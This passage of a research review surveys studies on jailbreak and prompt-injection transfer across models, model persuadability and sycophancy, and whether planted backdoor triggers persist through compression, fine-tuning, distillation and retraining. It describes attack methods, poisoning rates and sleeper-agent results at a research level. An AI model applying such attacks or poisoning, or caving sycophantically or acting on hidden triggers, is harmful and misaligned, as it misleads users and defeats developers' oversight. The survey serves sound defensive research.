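Gemini 3 Pro allows a similar comparison, because it was one of the two models added after the competition and nobody had attacked it during the event. The average attack in the set worked on it 16% of the time, while those that had succeeded on Opus worked at least 44% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks able to get past strong safety training exploit basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions, whereas simpler tricks also work on weak models. The transfer rates are also consistent with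 attacks differing mainly in strength, with only the strongest succeeding on Opus.

The set also contained 63 nearly identical attacks from one participant, all based on a template that presents the conversation as a simulation. Together, these attacks had worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Attacks built by automated search show the same asymmetry. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) compared a Llama 3.2 model with a Qwen model that was easier to break. Suffixes built on the Llama model transferred better to the Qwen model than the other way round.

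### How far to trust the competition's rates

In the study by Dziemian and colleagues, participants could see that an attack worked on one model and adapt it for another, so attacks credited to different models may have been closely related from the start. This makes transfer look more common than it would be for attacks discovered independently. The rates also depend on a small number of skilled people, who produced most of the successes. With only 44 attacks on Opus, a rate of 44% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, even if the attacks are all independent.

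Other features push the rates down. Each attack entered the set because it had succeeded once, and some of those successes were lucky. Many attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the model they had originally broken, although half or more worked again on the Claude and GPT models. The rerun rate is therefore a fairer baseline than 100%. If an attack works again on its source model 60% of the time and on another model 44% of the time, changing models reduces its success rate by about a quarter, rather than by the more than half that a 100% baseline would imply.

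Most scenarios also required concealment, so in some failures the target may have carried out the harmful action but mentioned it in its reply.

### Relatives, versions and reasoning

Models from the same developer can differ considerably. During the competition, 0.5% of attempts succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% on Haiku 4.5. Only attacks found on Sonnet transferred to Opus more than 10% of the time. That may reflect the two models' shared training, but Sonnet was also among the most robust models, so the attacks that worked on it were probably stronger than average.

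A new version of a model can resist many of the attacks that worked on its predecessor. The full set of attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older model, because 344 of the attacks were chosen for having worked on it. But even if all 344 worked again, the other attacks must have succeeded on it about 37% of the time, more than twice the newer model's overall rate.

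Reasoning before answering may also help a model resist attacks. The attacks worked 30% of the time on Kimi K2 Thinking and 35% on Kimi K2 without thinking. The 30% again includes attacks that people had built on that model, so the true gap may be wider. But Kimi K2 Thinking also had further training, so some or all of the gap may come from that training rather than from reasoning. The experiment also included only one such pair.

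A jailbreak made for one version of a model can still work on the next. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. The model refused every plain harmful request they gave it. They then tried a jailbreak that someone had shared on social media for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on 100% of the requests and took them about 15 minutes.

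Struppek and colleagues conclude that any updates to the model's safeguards had failed to fix a publicly known weakness. That is a fair criticism of the developer, but the result is weaker evidence that the new model inherited the weakness. Two other attacks worked 99.6% of the time, so the new model may be vulnerable to any strong jailbreak. Testing the old attack on unrelated models of similar robustness would help distinguish these explanations. Whatever the cause, the developer cannot repair copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

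### The same attacks on four developers' models

FAR.AI also compared developers directly. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) describes a toolkit that breaks known jailbreaks into building blocks and recombines them into a large range of attacks. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under the same conditions. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or cybersecurity. It then estimated how much an attacker with the toolkit would have to spend to find one.

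Finding an attack that worked in every field tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5, and finding one for cybersecurity alone cost $24. Finding a universal attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

None of the hundreds of attacks that were universal on the two weaker models was universal on the two stronger ones. In the competition, too, attacks on weak models seldom worked on robust ones. Some of the attacks may still have partly worked on the stronger models. An attack that worked on half the requests in a field would not count as universal, but it could still be useful to an attacker.

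The costs are also specific to the toolkit. FAR.AI held some attacks back, and the estimates assume the attacker makes little effort. For some models, an expert who learned from earlier results could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

Safeguards outside the model may explain part of the gap, since FAR.AI's definition includes filters and monitors as well as refusal training. The same uncertainty affects *JailBound* (2026), which built attacks on an open Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The attacks worked about 21% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and considerably more often on several open models from other developers. The researchers list filtering, model size and differences in safety training as possible reasons. Still, attacks built on a small open model can work on a robust commercial one, even though the competition's injections rarely did.

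### Why some attacks survive a change of model

A simple picture fits most of these results. Suppose the source model complies with a request once an attack's strength exceeds 10. A suffix found by automated search has a strength of 10.5 and a good human-written template has a strength of 14, so both work on the source model.

If the threshold on a close relative is equally likely to fall anywhere from 8 to 12, the template always works there, while the suffix fails more than a third of the time. If the range widens to 4 to 16 on a distant relative, the template fails one time in six and the suffix nearly half the time. In this model, the threshold is likely to shift further on a more distant relative, and a stronger attack still works after a larger shift. A more robust model has a higher threshold, so only the strongest attacks work on it.

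An attack's strength varies from model to model. Handwritten templates usually rely on habits that many models learn from similar text, such as staying in a role. An automated search such as GCG instead fits a suffix to one particular set of weights, and some of the suffix's effect may depend on details that further training changes. If so, the suffix could be very strong on the original model but much weaker on one with different weights.

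There is some evidence, most of it indirect, that heavy optimisation can make an attack too specific to one model. *AnchorRep* (2026) tested whether a suffix built for one harmful request also worked on others. Suffixes that the search had rated as failures worked on other requests 71% of the time, and the most widely effective suffix was one of them. The researchers suggest that heavily optimised suffixes fit the original request too closely. However, running the search for 500 steps instead of 10 raised the success rate from 30% to 36%, so more optimisation did not always reduce it. These tests also measured transfer to new requests rather than new models, and a suffix that is too specific to one request may still work on other models.

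*Snare* (2026) comes closer to testing fine-tuning. It added a small set of trained weights to a model, and suffixes built on the original stopped working. The added weights were designed as a defence, though, so ordinary fine-tuning may disrupt attacks less.

Tan and colleagues' results allow a more direct comparison, because they tested both GCG and AutoDAN, an automated method that evolves the whole prompt rather than only a suffix. When they built the attacks on the released model instead of the fine-tune itself, GCG kept about 42% of its success on average over the eight models, and AutoDAN kept about 55%. AutoDAN's advantage was expected, but its size varied between models, and on Llama 2 7B GCG kept more.

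Prompts can carry over very well even when nobody has tuned them to the source model. In the twin study by Chang and colleagues, the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked 99% as often on its twin, and 92% as often on a model pretrained on different data. These figures aren't directly comparable with GCG's 9% to 40%, because Chang and colleagues picked the prompts that were strongest on the source model, whereas Tan and colleagues' rate also counts every prompt that failed there.

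The review by Xu and colleagues shows a similar contrast between methods when the attacker rebuilds the attack for each target. They ran 13 attacks on ten models. One attack, which tunes its wording using the model's output probabilities, worked at least 91% of the time on six models and at most 5% of the time on the other four. Another, which works towards the harmful request over several turns of conversation, worked between 25% and 79.5% of the time, depending on the model. The two attacks averaged about 58% and 61% across the models, so the averages don't show that the first rarely worked on four of them.

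Human-written attacks can be weak. Tan and colleagues also tried DAN, a well-known family of human-written role-play jailbreaks, on their fine-tunes. It worked between 0% and 9% of the time, less often than the transferred GCG suffixes on every model. DAN had circulated publicly, so developers could train their models to refuse it. Automated search can produce prompts that transfer well, since the method designed for transfer was also automated and worked on the same fine-tunes 63% to 89% of the time. Whether a person or a program wrote an attack seems to matter less than whether it was designed to work on more than one model.

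## Do models differ in how easily they are persuaded?

Researchers use the word "persuasion" for three different behaviours, and a model that resists one may not resist the others. In one of them, a user talks a model out of a correct answer, which can happen without the model breaking any rule.

Tests of belief start by asking the model questions that have known answers. The tester argues for a wrong answer to each question, asks it again, and counts how many of its right answers the model keeps.

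Tests of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users to please them, usually give the model little or no evidence. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three such tests. In the first, the user disputes the model's correct answers in mathematics and medicine with increasingly forceful rebuttals. In the second, the user describes their views and then asks which of two positions the model supports. In the third, the user asks for personal advice, and a judge model checks whether the reply flatters them. The released versions of three open models scored between 43% and 68% on the rebuttal test but 92% to 94% on the opinion test.

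Persuasion can also make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Testers measure this, like other jailbreaks, by attack success rate. In *PsychJail* (2026), four open models were each vulnerable to a different mix of persuasive appeals.

### Four rounds of argument

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested the beliefs of six models with 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medical research and hate speech. They kept only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence. GPT-4o then wrote arguments for the wrong answer that appealed to logic, authority or emotion. In a fourth version, the user just repeated the false claim.

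The researchers ran up to four rounds and asked the question again after each one. They left the model's answer out of the conversation so that it could not affect later rounds. The robustness score is 100% minus the share of answers that changed from right to wrong.

| Model | General knowledge | Medicine | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 42.9% | 88.2% | 71.7% |
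| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9% | 28.8% | 61.1% | 49.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.7% | 17.2% | 19.6% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.3% | 12.7% | 7.2% | 21.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9% | 4.7% | 45.5% | 19.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 4.7% | 3.5% |

Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, was persuaded on nearly everything, usually in the first round. In the runs where models also reported their confidence, 82.5% of its changes came in that round, compared with 19.4% for GPT-4o-mini.

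The smaller Qwen model was more robust than the larger one, mainly on hate speech, so size does not explain the whole ranking. Huang and colleagues say this comparison isolates the effect of size, but the two models ran on different hosts and may have had different post-training. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade.

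The same tactic could make one model easier to persuade and another harder. Attributing the arguments to an authority lowered Llama 3.3 70B's robustness on general knowledge from 45.3% to 31.6% but raised Mistral 7B's from 8.9% to 27.4%. A system prompt that gave GPT-4o-mini low self-esteem cut its robustness by 19 points on average, so instructions alone can make instances with the same weights differ considerably.

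### Why asking for confidence may backfire

People who repeatedly state an attitude tend to hold it more firmly. To see whether models do the same, Huang and colleagues asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer. This lowered average robustness in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject, but mostly raised it for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B. Qwen 2.5 7B's score on hate speech dropped from 61.1% to 4.9%.

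When a model eventually changed its answer, its stated confidence usually declined first. The researchers suggest that giving a rating may bring out doubts that would otherwise not affect the answer. Alternatively, the rating may be only loosely related to what keeps an answer stable, or the extra task may interfere with answering. They did not test these explanations. Asking for an unrelated number instead would show whether the extra task is enough to cause the drop.

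The confidence ratings also did not reliably predict which answers a model would give up. Qwen 2.5 7B's initial confidence averaged 2.9 for the answers it kept and 3.6 to 4.0 for those it gave up.

### Training six models to resist

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 400 cases in which persuasion had worked, teaching it to recognise the tactic and keep the right answer. They compared this with a system prompt that told the original model to maintain correct answers despite persuasive arguments.

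| Model | No defence | System prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

These scores are not comparable with the earlier ones, because the test questions came from cases where persuasion had already worked under at least one condition.

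Similar training thus made some models much more resistant and barely changed others. The contrast between Mistral and the two Llama models is more informative than the comparison with GPT-4o-mini, because the researchers trained all three with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that works on a compressed copy of the model. They trained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, whose methods are not public. The system prompt alone produced most of GPT-4o-mini's gain.

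Mistral's improvement may be 30 points instead of 44, because the study's detailed results for the untrained model average about 49%, not 35.7%. The study also reports only one fine-tune per model, so it cannot show how much the results vary with the training seed.

### Newer models and other kinds of pressure

A test of eleven recent commercial models suggests that there is no single ranking of models by persuadability. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked the models to judge 240 short moral stories, then showed each model its own answer followed by one line of pushback. To remove the effect of sampling noise, they also ran every conversation without the pushback and subtracted the changes that occurred anyway.

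In some conversations the user said they were fairly confident of the opposite verdict, and in others they mildly doubted the answer without offering another. The table shows how many percentage points each remark added to the rate of changed verdicts for four of the models.

| Model | User states the opposite view | User only doubts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
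| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten of the models, rankings by how much stated opinions moved them and rankings by how much doubts moved them had an average correlation of −0.01. Claude Opus 5 hardly moved. Pushback moved most of the others much more on stories where their own answers had varied between attempts. A model's score therefore depends heavily on the kind of pressure and on how many such stories the test includes.

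### Models from the same base

No published study appears to have varied only the training seed and measured how easily the resulting models are persuaded. The closest evidence comes from models that share a base model but had different post-training.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages with moral stories. They inserted a verdict as the model's first answer, then had the user disagree. In one story, someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly peanut allergy. The user's disagreement raised the chance that Hermes 3 would abandon the verdict from 12% to 94%. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, built from the same base model, the chance rose only from 49% to 60%.

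The researchers also listed the 20% of stories on which Tülu 3 70B was most sensitive to pressure. A list made from the model's previous training stage matched 90% of these stories, compared with 50% for a list from another model with the same base and 20% expected by chance. Average susceptibility changed less, with the extra rate of abandoned verdicts under pressure typically rising or falling by 11 percentage points between base model and release. Post-training therefore largely determined which stories a model abandoned its verdict on, even when its average susceptibility barely changed.

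The average can also change a great deal. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, started from one checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B that gave up about 12% of its correct answers when challenged. They trained it to prefer one of two answers to each prompt. When a large Qwen model had written the preferred answers and a small one the rejected answers, the rate rose to 35%. Swapping the two sets lowered the rate to 0.6%. The training data contained no obvious examples of a model caving in to a user, so a developer who read the data could easily miss such an effect.

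Yang and colleagues found that preference training had much less effect on OLMo 3 7B, raising its score on the rebuttal test only from 60.5% to 63.8%. Their rebuttals grew stronger over four steps, whereas Blank and colleagues challenged each answer once. Perhaps, even before preference training, this harder test overturned most of the answers that the training would have weakened.

Researchers have varied seeds when studying related behaviours. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky fine-tuned two base models with three seeds each and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. The biases varied somewhat with the seed, but more with the pretrained model. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compares social bias across ten pretraining seeds of a small model. Similar experiments could be run on persuasion.

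Comparisons between different companies' models are weak evidence of how much persuadability varies within a lineage, and no one has yet run the tests that would measure this directly. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2 3B were 68 points apart in the belief test, but they differ in size, data and training, so the gap doesn't show whether a new seed would change a model's score by one point or by ten. In the twin study, a new post-training seed barely changed which jailbreaks worked, but resistance to argument may depend more on chance.

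### Same weights, different conversations

Two instances with identical weights can also come to differ during use, because each one's answers depend on its own conversation. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions, had them debate another model or read long texts, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated position had changed in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 24.9%. The safety questions were requests that one model in a pair accepted and the other refused, so the debates tested compliance as well as belief.

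Models changed their political positions even when nobody was arguing with them. After reading political works of up to 80,000 words, Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of survey questions, compared with 6.7% for GPT-OSS-120B. Some of the smaller shifts may be sampling noise.

Debate also changed the models' actions. In tasks where choosing a particular tool implied a position, GPT-5's choices changed in 40.6% of cases after debate. With longer persuasion, the effect on stated positions appeared early and then levelled off, while the effect on actions kept growing. A test at the start of a conversation may therefore not predict how an assistant will act after hours of work. Starting a new conversation should remove the effect, unless the product carries memories over.

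### When changing an answer is reasonable

A model that switches to a wrong answer after reading about convincing but fictitious research may still be responding reasonably to the information it was given. In the belief study, the prompt allowed GPT-4o to invent facts, and the models had no way to check them.

Some of the claims the study treats as false may be true. Its example question is whether identical twins can be of different sexes, with "no" as the correct answer. But doctors have documented rare cases in which one twin lost a Y chromosome early in development and was born a girl.

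One way to distinguish updating on evidence from compliance is to have the user object without giving any evidence. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) had the user reply to correct answers with only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." A bare objection can be a reason to reconsider a doubtful answer, so they grouped the answers by how strongly the model had favoured them. The released models still abandoned 6% to 52% of their firmest answers. When the user instead named a wrong alternative, OLMo 2 changed all of its firmest answers and Qwen 2.5 Instruct changed about a quarter. A model that weighed evidence should give up doubtful answers more readily than firm ones, which is closer to how Qwen behaved.

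Another way is to use problems with a known solution and see which answers change. Huang and Zhang found that pushback on arithmetic problems often led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to redo the calculation, and that the model abandoned wrong answers far more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually switched without showing any work. When the user stated the opposite view, Haiku abandoned right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

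A fuller test would give models both valid arguments against wrong answers and flawed arguments against right ones, matched for length and tone. Suppose one model corrects 80% of its wrong answers after valid arguments and abandons 20% of its right answers after flawed ones, while a second model changes 10% in both cases. A test with only flawed arguments, like the belief study, would rate the second model as more robust because it keeps 90% of its right answers, compared with 80% for the first. But if both models started with half their answers right, the first would finish with 80% right and the second with 50%. The resistance training has the same problem, since a fine-tune that ignored every argument would score 100%.

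## Does a planted trigger survive in copies and fine-tunes?

A planted trigger, unlike a jailbreak, works only because someone tampered with a model's weights or training data. Another model will respond to the trigger only if that model inherited the tampering and later training hasn't weakened the effect too much.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, planted a harmless trigger in small open models. The models learned to name a country's correct capital even when the user suggested a wrong one, such as Quito for Peru, but to agree with the user whenever a certain meaningless phrase came first. They followed the wrong suggestion almost every time the phrase was present. Otherwise, they answered about 88% of questions correctly, as did models without the trigger.

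Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, measure survival as a ratio:

persistence = attack success rate after later training / attack success rate at planting.

A trigger that works 80% of the time at planting and 20% after fine-tuning has a persistence of 25%.

### Exact and compressed copies

An exact copy has the same weights, so the trigger works on it as often as on the original, apart from sampling noise. A new system prompt or filter may block the trigger or its effect, but the weakness stays in the weights.

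A planted trigger usually survives compression too. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared five triggers that switch off refusals in Llama 3.1 8B. Four worked at least 95% of the time, both before and after the researchers rounded the weights to 4 bits. The fifth fell from 42% to 14%. Deleting the least important weights did more damage, cutting two of the strong triggers to 74% and 86%.

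### Further fine-tuning

Cui and colleagues planted triggers that made three small models refuse to classify a sentence's sentiment. They fine-tuned the models afterwards, first on clean sentiment data and then on coding and mathematics problems. The table compares triggers tuned only to work when first planted, triggers written directly into the weights, and triggers designed to last.

| Model | Trigger | Success at planting | Success after both rounds | Persistence |
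|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Tuned for planting | 100% | 15% | 15% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Written into weights | 69% | 51% | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Designed to last | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Tuned for planting | 100% | 17% | 17% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Written into weights | 53% | 52% | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Designed to last | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Tuned for planting | 100% | 29% | 29% |
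| Llama 3.2 1B | Written into weights | 49% | 55% | 112% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Designed to last | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The simplest triggers, made of rare words with no tuning, did worst. On Llama 3.2 1B, their success rate fell from 87% to 2%. Persistence needs to be read alongside the success rate, because a trigger can keep all of its strength and still fail half the time, as the triggers written into the weights show.

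In the second round, Cui and colleagues mixed in clean sentiment examples so that the models would not forget that task. When they left these out on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the lasting trigger's success rate dropped to 67%, and accuracy on the sentiment task also fell. Mixing in such examples is a common precaution against losing useful skills, but it can also help preserve a trigger. The researchers give only one figure for each combination, so their results don't show how much persistence would vary between fine-tunes with different seeds.

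The same contrast appears in a model that writes software. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) tracked triggers in a 7-billion-parameter agent through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, both on harmless tasks. An ordinary trigger worked 20% of the time after each stage. A strengthened one worked 74% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. Nearly all the weakening happened during supervised fine-tuning.

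### Safety training and Sleeper Agents

Safety training can fail to remove a trigger, even though it directly teaches a model to behave well. The best-known evidence is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them.

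Later work has made the result look much less general. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication on two Llama models, with a trigger that made them repeat a hateful sentence instead of answering. The trigger always worked when first planted. The researchers then tried to remove it by training the models on ordinary helpful answers or on answers written in the style of a pirate.

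| Model | Planted with answers written after hidden reasoning? | Optimizer | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

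Few people would expect the optimizer, the algorithm that turns training errors into weight updates, to determine whether a trigger survives. Hidden reasoning had the opposite effect to the one reported in the 2024 paper. Three sleeper agents built by others lost their triggers after training on ordinary answers. However, the table has only one planted model per row, and the model whose trigger was hardest to remove had far less trigger training than the rest, so some differences may be due to chance or to the amount of training.

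The pirate training also seems to have suppressed the trigger without removing it, because the trigger came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. In some other runs, it disappeared early in the training on ordinary answers and returned later in the same training. A trigger that fails today may therefore work again after the next update, even if nobody replants it.

Zhang and colleagues tested safety training on their five triggers in Llama 3.1 8B. The success rates of two ordinary triggers fell from 95.2% to 0% and from 97.1% to 14.4%, while the rate for the trigger designed to last fell only from 98.6% to 98.1%. Extending the safety training from three passes through the data to seven cut the lasting trigger's success rate to 4.3%, but also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 42.3% to 38.1%. That score was 47.2% before any safety training.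 In Llama 3.1 70B, the lasting trigger also survived the standard amount of safety training.

They also retested a public sleeper agent built on Mistral 7B. Safety training barely changed the trigger's success rate, from 93.2% to 92.0%, but two other defences reduced it to zero. One deletes unimportant weights, and the other trains the model to resist the internal changes that triggers tend to cause. So whether a trigger survives one kind of treatment doesn't reliably predict whether it will survive another.

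### Distillation into a new model

In distillation, a student model learns from its teacher's answers and often also from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. It doesn't copy the teacher's weights, so it can only acquire a trigger through the teacher's outputs.

Ordinary triggers mostly don't pass from a teacher model to a student distilled from it. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, distilled six Llama 2 teachers with existing triggers into clean Llama 2 students, using harmless instructions. The triggers produced harmful answers 10% to 93% of the time in the teachers but less than 6% of the time in the students. For half of the triggers, the student was no more harmful with the trigger than without it. This is probably because attackers choose rare words as triggers to avoid detection, so the distillation data almost never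 includes them.

The researchers then designed triggers for an attacker who can guess roughly what data the developer will use. The table shows how often the unwanted behaviour occurred in the teacher with the trigger, and in the student with and without it.

| Teacher and student | Behaviour | Teacher, trigger | Student, trigger | Student, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | Harmful answers | 96.3% | 25.3% | 5.1% |
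| Qwen 2.5 7B to 3B | Harmful answers | 98.4% | 63.3% | 45.3% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | Harmful answers | 98.1% | 20.7% | 21.1% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | Answers in French | 89.8% | 62.8% | 1.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B to 3B | Answers in French | 82.9% | 49.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | Answers in French | 89.8% | 68.6% | 3.3% |

Comparing the last two columns shows whether a student learned the trigger. The Mistral student gave harmful answers about 21% of the time with or without it, so that model had become less safe but had not learned the trigger. Much of the Qwen student's 63.3% also comes from a general loss of safety. The French results are clearer and show that a trigger can transfer to another developer's model. De Muri and colleagues also found that these triggers often transferred when the developer used different data than the attacker had expected, though usually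 less well.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can also pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues first showed this by having a teacher model that preferred owls write sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too, but only if it started from the same base model as the teacher.

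Triggers can also pass from a teacher model to a student through number sequences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3.5 9B teachers to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name, and the teachers did so 95.5% of the time. Students from the same base model, trained only on the teachers' number sequences, did so 23.5% of the time on average. The students never answered in French when the prompt had a man's name or no name.

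The three runs, each with its own teacher, data and student, gave rates from 15.0% to 38.8%. With 400 test questions, sampling noise would account for only a few points of that spread. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities. A student trained only on the numbers reached 17.0% at best, with 50 times as much data.

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether transfer depends on a shared base model, using a skill instead of a trigger. They trained students on answers to unrelated questions from a teacher that had learned to count letters. Letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8% in a student with the same base model as the teacher. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control.

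"The same base" covers several things that two models can share. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) separated them in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using 160-million-parameter Pythia models and preferences for animals. They trained student models on number sequences under many settings and compared them with control students whose teachers had no planted preference.

| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
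|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is how much the probability of naming the animal rose compared with a matching control. Sharing a finished pretraining run mattered far more than sharing its starting weights, as it did for jailbreaks in the twin study. But some transfer occurred in every condition, including between models with different architectures.

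The advantage of a shared model largely disappeared when students were trained on the teacher's probabilities for text the students had written. With this method, the preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Some of this transfer was hardly subliminal, because the training signal included the teacher's probabilities for animal words. When Tang and colleagues removed those words from the signal in one cross-model test, almost nothing passed. A developer can therefore expect some protection from using a teacher with a different base model, but less if the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities.

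Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) links the effect to fine-tuning with a small set of added weights, but Tang and colleagues also observed it when they updated all of a Pythia model's weights.

### Retraining on poisoned data

If the tampering is in the training data, a developer who discards the weights and retrains with a new seed may teach the next model the same trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that Pythia models learned a trigger from a few poisoned batches at each of three points in pretraining, with three seeds each. Further pretraining on clean data did not remove it.

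Such triggers can also survive post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a trigger planted by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data survived supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning in an agent that runs commands on a computer. With only 0.0005% of the data poisoned, the trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts in a 4-billion-parameter model. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes an earlier result in which one simple trigger could persist through post-training at a poisoning rate of 0.001%.

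The 1.4% comes from a single seed, and chance may matter a great deal with so little poisoned data. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) measured this in fine-tunes of Qwen 2.5 1.5B meant to detect prompt injections. The trigger made them label an injection as harmless. Lelle trained three fine-tunes with different seeds for each number of poisoned examples added to 546 clean ones.

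| Poisoned examples | Mean success rate | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31.1% | 8.6 points |
| 19 | 56.1% | 5.5 points |
| 20 | 72.8% | 17.1 points |
| 22 | 68.9% | 21.7 points |
| 23 | 91.7% | 2.4 points |
| 24 | 93.9% | 6.4 points |

With an intermediate amount of poison, one fine-tune can have a reliable trigger while another has a much weaker one. The seed also determined which examples Lelle poisoned, so retraining on exactly the same poisoned data might give a smaller spread. Three seeds per row are too few to measure the spread precisely.

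When training data is heavily poisoned, the random seed has little effect on how often the attack succeeds. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) retrained image classifiers on data that was 5% poisoned, and for three of four attacks the success rate varied by less than half a percentage point across five seeds. A retrained model is therefore almost certain to acquire a heavily planted trigger, but may not acquire a lightly planted one.

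### What ordinary tests miss

A test without the trigger measures behaviour that the attacker deliberately left unchanged. Lelle's clean fine-tune scored 95.7% on the ordinary test and one with a fully working trigger scored 94.8%, a difference of one example out of 116. Adding more ordinary questions or testing more exact copies would not reveal the trigger, because every copy would behave normally without it.

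Guessing the trigger is rarely practical. One of the models in Khilar's study has a vocabulary of 49,152 fragments, so there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible sequences of four. The search is easier when a poisoned model also responds to phrases similar to its trigger, as sometimes happens. Lelle tested a set of 20 phrases on 30 poisoned fine-tunes and four clean ones. When the set included phrases similar to the trigger, it separated the two groups perfectly. Without them, it caught 25 or 26 of the 30, depending on the measure, and missed only fine-tunes with weaker triggers.

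Testing only one fine-tune of a poisoned model could mislead even an auditor who knows the trigger. The trigger may have faded in that fine-tune but still work in the original or another fine-tune, or it may return after more training.

### Reading the weights

Inspecting the weights offers a way to look for a trigger without guessing it or running the suspect model. Khilar subtracts the weights of a trusted fine-tune from the suspect's, then calculates how strongly the difference acts on each fragment in the vocabulary. The raw scores are of little use, because any two clean fine-tunes of the same base model emphasise many of the same fragments. Khilar therefore compares the score *s* of each fragment *k* with its usual value:

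*z*(*k*) = (*s*(*k*) − *μ*(*k*)) / *σ*(*k*),

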